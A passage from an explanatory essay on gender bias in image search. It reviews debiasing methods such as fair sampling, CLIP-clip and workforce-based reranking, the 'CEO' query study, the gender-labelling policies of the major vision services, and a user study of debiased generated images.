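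Kay and colleagues expect no significant loss of quality if the engine also finds equally professional pictures of the minority gender. Their own data make this doubtful, because the preference for stereotyped pages remained in the ratings after they adjusted for how professional and competent each participant's chosen picture looked. But they adjusted for only that one of the eight pictures, so better pictures across the whole page might still help.

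Better pictures are worth having under any of the three options, because they improve a page without anyone having to settle the right proportion.

### A score for lopsided results

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, chose the equal split as their target. Their score for one query compares the pictures that show only men with those that show only women:

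score = (men-only − women-only) / (men-only + women-only)

If no picture shows only men or only women, the score is 0. Suppose the top ten has six men-only pictures, two women-only pictures and two that show both or nobody. The score is then (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Adding 1 and halving the result gives men's share of the single-gender pictures, which is 75% here.

The score can mislead when few pictures show people, since one man and nine landscapes give the maximum of 1. Averages can also hide stereotypes. An engine that returned only men for "engineer" and only women for "nurse" would score 1 and −1, which average to 0.

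The researchers used captions from two research collections, COCO and Flickr30K, as queries after removing the gender words. For example, "A man with a red helmet on a small moped" became "A person with a red helmet on a small moped". They tested CLIP and SCAN, which was trained on these collections. The average score for the top ten results was between 0.21 and 0.40, and the bias was always toward men.

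Part of this bias comes from the collections. About 69% of the gender-labelled pictures in COCO show men, so a random draw from those pictures would score about 0.38. The scores therefore don't show that the models add to the imbalance already in the collections. To balance the results, a search engine would have to rank pictures of women higher than a random ordering would.

### Two ways to change the model

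Wang, Liu and Wang call their first method fair sampling, and it changes how a model learns. In ordinary training, SCAN receives a caption, the matching picture and a wrong picture. There is a penalty unless the matching picture beats the wrong one by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, margin − similarity of right picture + similarity of wrong picture)

If most training pictures show men, most of the wrong pictures paired with captions during training also show men, and the researchers argue that this skews what the model learns. So when a caption doesn't mention gender, they draw the wrong picture from the men-only pictures half the time and from the women-only pictures the other half. They keep the usual procedure for captions that do mention gender, so that the model can still handle a search for "a woman surfing".

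Fair sampling on its own reduced accuracy too much. On Flickr30K it cut the bias score by 22.5%, but it also cut the share of searches with the right picture in the top ten by 10.9%. The researchers settled on a mixture that weights the new penalty at 40% and the old one at 60%.

Their second method, CLIP-clip, works on a finished model and needs no retraining. CLIP turns each picture into a list of about 500 numbers. For each position in the list, the researchers estimate the mutual information between the number *v* and the picture's gender label *g*:

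mutual information = average of ln[ *p*(*v*, *g*) / (*p*(*v*) · *p*(*g*)) ]

This is zero if the number is unrelated to gender. They delete the 100 positions most strongly related to gender from every picture's list and from the query's list, then rank the pictures by cosine similarity as before.

| Collection and method | Bias score, before | Bias score, after | Right picture first, before | Right picture first, after |
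|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, fair sampling | 0.251 | 0.235 | 47.7% | 49.7% |
| COCO, CLIP-clip | 0.265 | 0.206 | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| Flickr30K, fair sampling | 0.396 | 0.354 | 41.4% | 35.8% |
| Flickr30K, CLIP-clip | 0.359 | 0.295 | 67.2% | 63.9% |

(The COCO rows use test sets of 1,000 pictures, and the bias scores are for the top ten.)

With fair sampling, accuracy was slightly higher than the original model's on COCO, but on Flickr30K the right picture came first noticeably less often. The paper calls the accuracy "comparable" with the original model's, which fits the COCO result but not the Flickr30K one.

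The reductions are also small in absolute terms. CLIP-clip cut the Flickr30K score by 17.7%, which is equivalent to lowering men's share of the single-gender pictures from roughly 68% to 65%. Deleting more positions doesn't solve the problem, because with 400 deleted, the right picture came first in only 11.3% of COCO searches. The effect is probably limited partly because the method tests each position separately, so it can miss positions that contain almost no information about gender individually but reveal it in combination.

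The researchers also tried CLIP-clip on the occupation pictures that Kay and colleagues had collected from Google. For each occupation, they measured the difference between the name's similarity to pictures of men and its similarity to pictures of women. The average difference fell by 42%, although it grew for "doctor" and "police officer". They did not report the gender mix of a ranked page for these pictures, so the effect on what users would see is unknown.

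### Did Google fix "CEO"?

A search company can also correct the results for individual queries, especially ones that attract bad publicity. "CEO" was the best-known example from the 2015 study, and by the early 2020s Google's results for it matched US statistics. Feng and Shah's *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022) tested whether the improvement held when the query was changed slightly.

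Improvements in the gender balance of results for "CEO" mostly did not carry over to similar searches. In the researchers' screenshots from Google and Bing, "CEO United States" returned almost only men and "CEO UK" only men. "Chief executive officer" also gave a different share of women from "CEO". The researchers then searched for ten occupations on Google, Baidu, Naver (a South Korean engine) and Yandex, with and without "United States". Adding those words changed the share of women on all four engines, most clearly in the first 50 pictures. Shah told the University of Washington that the problem needs a systematic solution instead of a "whack-a-mole" approach.

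But adding a country can change what a query means. "CEO" may bring up stock photographs of people in suits, while "CEO United States" may bring up news pictures of people who run famous companies. According to figures quoted in *Fairness in Image Search*, women held only 6% of chief executive positions at S&P 500 companies, far below their share of all US chief executives. An almost entirely male page could therefore be fairly accurate for the people it shows. Feng and Shah's test shows that the improvement was narrow, but without access to Google's ranking system they couldn't establish that Google had adjusted "CEO" by hand.

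### Reordering the results

As a more systematic remedy, Feng and Shah propose three ways to reorder the pictures after an engine has chosen them. The first swaps pictures at random. The second also swaps at random but is less likely to move pictures near the top, which are probably the most relevant. The third uses workforce statistics and works like this:

1. Keep the first picture where it is.
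2. Compare the gender mix so far with the workforce.
3. Find the gender that falls furthest short of its workforce share, and move up the next picture of that gender.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down the page.

If women make up 25% of an occupation and the results begin with six men followed by a woman, the first man stays in first place. Women are then 0% of the results so far, so the woman moves from seventh place to second. Men fill the next two places, which makes women 25% of the first four pictures.

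In an occupation with 6% women, such as truck driving, the same rule would also put a woman second and the next woman 18th. The top row would overrepresent women, because one woman is more than 6% of a short row.

Feng and Shah measured bias as the divergence between the workforce and the results, averaged over lists of every length from one picture to 200. A perfect match gives 0. If women are 30% of the workforce and 10% of the pictures, the divergence for that list is:

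0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.1) + 0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.15

The table shows some of the results for Google, with the random methods at their strongest setting.

| Query, plus "United States" | Original | Random swaps | Swaps that protect the top | Workforce target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
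| Primary school teacher | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

Only the method with a workforce target reduced bias for all ten occupations. According to the paper, random swaps normally help when the original bias is above 0.1, but at this setting they reduced it for only four of the seven occupations above that level. Random swaps can break up a block of men at the top of the results, but they can't correct a shortage of women further down, and they can worsen a ranking that was already good.

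Reordering can't add pictures that the engine didn't return. If 20 of 200 pictures show women and the target is 30%, the pictures of women run out after about 67 results, and all the remaining pictures show men. This matters little to a user who looks at only the first three rows. Feng and Shah didn't measure how much the new order reduced relevance, or ask users to judge the new order.

*Fairness in Image Search* (2023) did put relevance into the calculation. Its method starts with Google's top 100 pictures for each of ten occupations and builds a new list one picture at a time, always adding the picture with the lowest cost:

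cost = *w*₁ · (distance between the picture's contents and the query) + *w*₂ · (gender divergence)

The two weights add up to 1. To compute the first term, software lists the objects in a picture and measures how far their names are in meaning from the query. The second term rises when the gender mix of the list so far differs from that of the full set of 100.

This limits what the method can achieve, because it aims for neither an equal split nor the gender split in the workforce. In the results for "chief executive officer", 51 pictures showed men, 11 showed women, and the rest showed both or were unclear. Women were therefore 18% of the clear cases, and a page with a perfect fairness score would keep them near that share throughout. The method can move women up from the bottom of the results, but it doesn't correct a shortage of women in the results the engine returns.

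Tests with different weights produced "no clear winner" between relevance and fairness. However, the paper measured relevance by whether each picture stayed in the same block of 30 as in Google's original order, so moving an excellent picture of a female engineer from 35th place to fifth would count as an error. The real loss of relevance could be smaller than these tests suggest. Only users could judge that, and the study didn't include any.

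Reordering by gender also requires knowing the gender of the people in each picture, and software is not very good at identifying this in ordinary search results. In the 2023 study, Amazon Rekognition's labels matched human labels for 79% of the pictures, and the best free software's matched for 59%. Feng and Shah had to pay people to label the pictures for queries where Rekognition found few faces.

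Even a modest error rate in labelling gender can undo much of the correction. Suppose 10% of the people in a set of results are women, and the software mistakes one in ten people of each gender for the other. Half of those it labels as women will then be men. If the engine fills 30% of the page with people labelled as women, only about 16% of the people on the page will actually be women.

### Taggers that stop naming gender

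These remedies for search rely on gender labels, but Google's tagger has returned "person" instead of "man" or "woman" since 2020. When VentureBeat reported the change, it asked Microsoft and Amazon whether they would do the same.

The change prevents a kind of error that better training could never fully remove, because no tagger with only two gender categories can correctly label a non-binary person. It does not reduce bias in the other labels, and the tagger could still fail to detect women more often than men.

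Auditors can no longer check how often Cloud Vision identifies women as women and men as men, or use it to count women and men in search results.

Blind users lose information that some of them value when a photograph of a colleague's family is described only as "four people". But they also have little chance of catching a wrong guess about gender, so the best choice for them isn't obvious.

### What Microsoft and Amazon do

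In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its face analysis service would stop predicting gender, age, emotion, smiles, hair and makeup. The change applied to new customers immediately and to existing customers after June 30, 2023. The company said that open access to these predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. But it kept the technology for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, an app that describes objects for people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022).

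A separate Microsoft service that writes captions still names gender by default. Microsoft's *Image captions (version 4.0)* says that captions use "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" unless a developer chooses a setting that replaces these words with "person". Later documentation, under a newer product name, describes the same default. Microsoft's *Overview* of automatic alt text lists calling an adult woman "girl" as one of the service's rare "embarrassing errors" and recommends the version with the neutral setting. Many developers never change a default, so Microsoft's face analysis policy may have little effect on the captions people read.

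In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a customer who posts as mm reported that the neutral setting still produced "a person with her eyes closed". If that example is typical, the software still guessed the person's gender and then replaced only some of the gendered words. Replacing words also can't change what else the caption mentions, such as a woman's smile or a man's job.

Amazon has kept Rekognition's two gender categories. It tells customers not to use the predictions to determine anyone's gender identity, and says the predictions are best suited to overall statistics, such as the percentage of users who are female. Search auditors use them this way, but errors that lean toward one gender distort the statistics even in a large sample.

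### Do users accept corrected pictures?

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pictures generated before and after the prompts were rewritten to avoid stereotypes. They gave DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stability AI's Core model 100 prompts about nationalities, occupations and character or appearance. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each prompt, and the generators made a second set of pictures.

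GPT-4o also checked both sets against a list of possible stereotypes, such as those about gender, age, clothing and background. For occupations, the share of items on the list that it judged stereotypical fell from 35% to 11%. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with 88% of them.

In hour-long interviews, 17 people in the United States saw the pictures in a display that imitated a search page. They didn't learn until the end that the pictures were AI-generated. Each of them compared the original and corrected pictures for nine prompts:

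| Preference | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pictures | 72 | 47% |
| Original pictures | 66 | 43% |
| Similar or undecided | 15 | 10% |

Excluding the undecided cases, 52% of the choices favoured the corrected pictures. The 95% confidence interval would be about 44% to 61% if the choices were independent, but it should be wider because each person made nine choices. The result rules out a strong general dislike of the corrected pictures among these participants, but little else. The participants were also an unusual group, because the researchers recruited them on Reddit and selected for diversity. Nine were Black, six Asian and two white.

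The result doesn't show how users feel about gender balance, because the new prompts changed clothes, settings and the number of people but often left the main person's gender as it was. Every dietitian was still a woman, and every "furious" person was still a man. For "CEO", a mixed group around a conference table replaced a lone white man. Someone who preferred the original might have wanted a picture of one chief executive, whoever it showed.

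Participants often chose pictures that felt relatable, suited the context or looked attractive, even when these were less accurate. Before seeing any pictures, they rarely mentioned gender when describing what they expected. One participant wanted some men among the results for "a beautiful person". Another said that the original pictures, mostly of white women, matched their idea of beauty, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it. This suggests that people's expectations poorly predict which results they would accept.

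These findings may not apply to search. Rewriting a generator's prompt changes every picture, and Barve and colleagues found that it could make the pictures generic or less relevant to the subject. After the correction, the pictures for "a felon" hardly seemed to fit the prompt. A search engine can move a photograph of a real female engineer up the page without changing any of the photographs, so users might accept a corrected search page more readily than a corrected generator.

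The closest evidence from search itself is less encouraging, because participants in the 2015 study preferred stereotyped pages. But they didn't know that anyone had adjusted the pages, and nobody asked whether they would accept a less typical page for the sake of fairness. People who knew the reason for the adjustment might judge the same page more kindly, or they might resent it as manipulation.

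Search engines could also tell users about the bias and leave the results unchanged. Summaries of a generator's bias made people trust AI less, but this doesn't show that they would prefer a corrected page. An optional control would let users choose between results that match the workforce and an equal split, rather than imposing one target on everybody. However, it would mainly help people who already suspect a problem, and most participants in the 2018 experiment accepted skewed results as objective.
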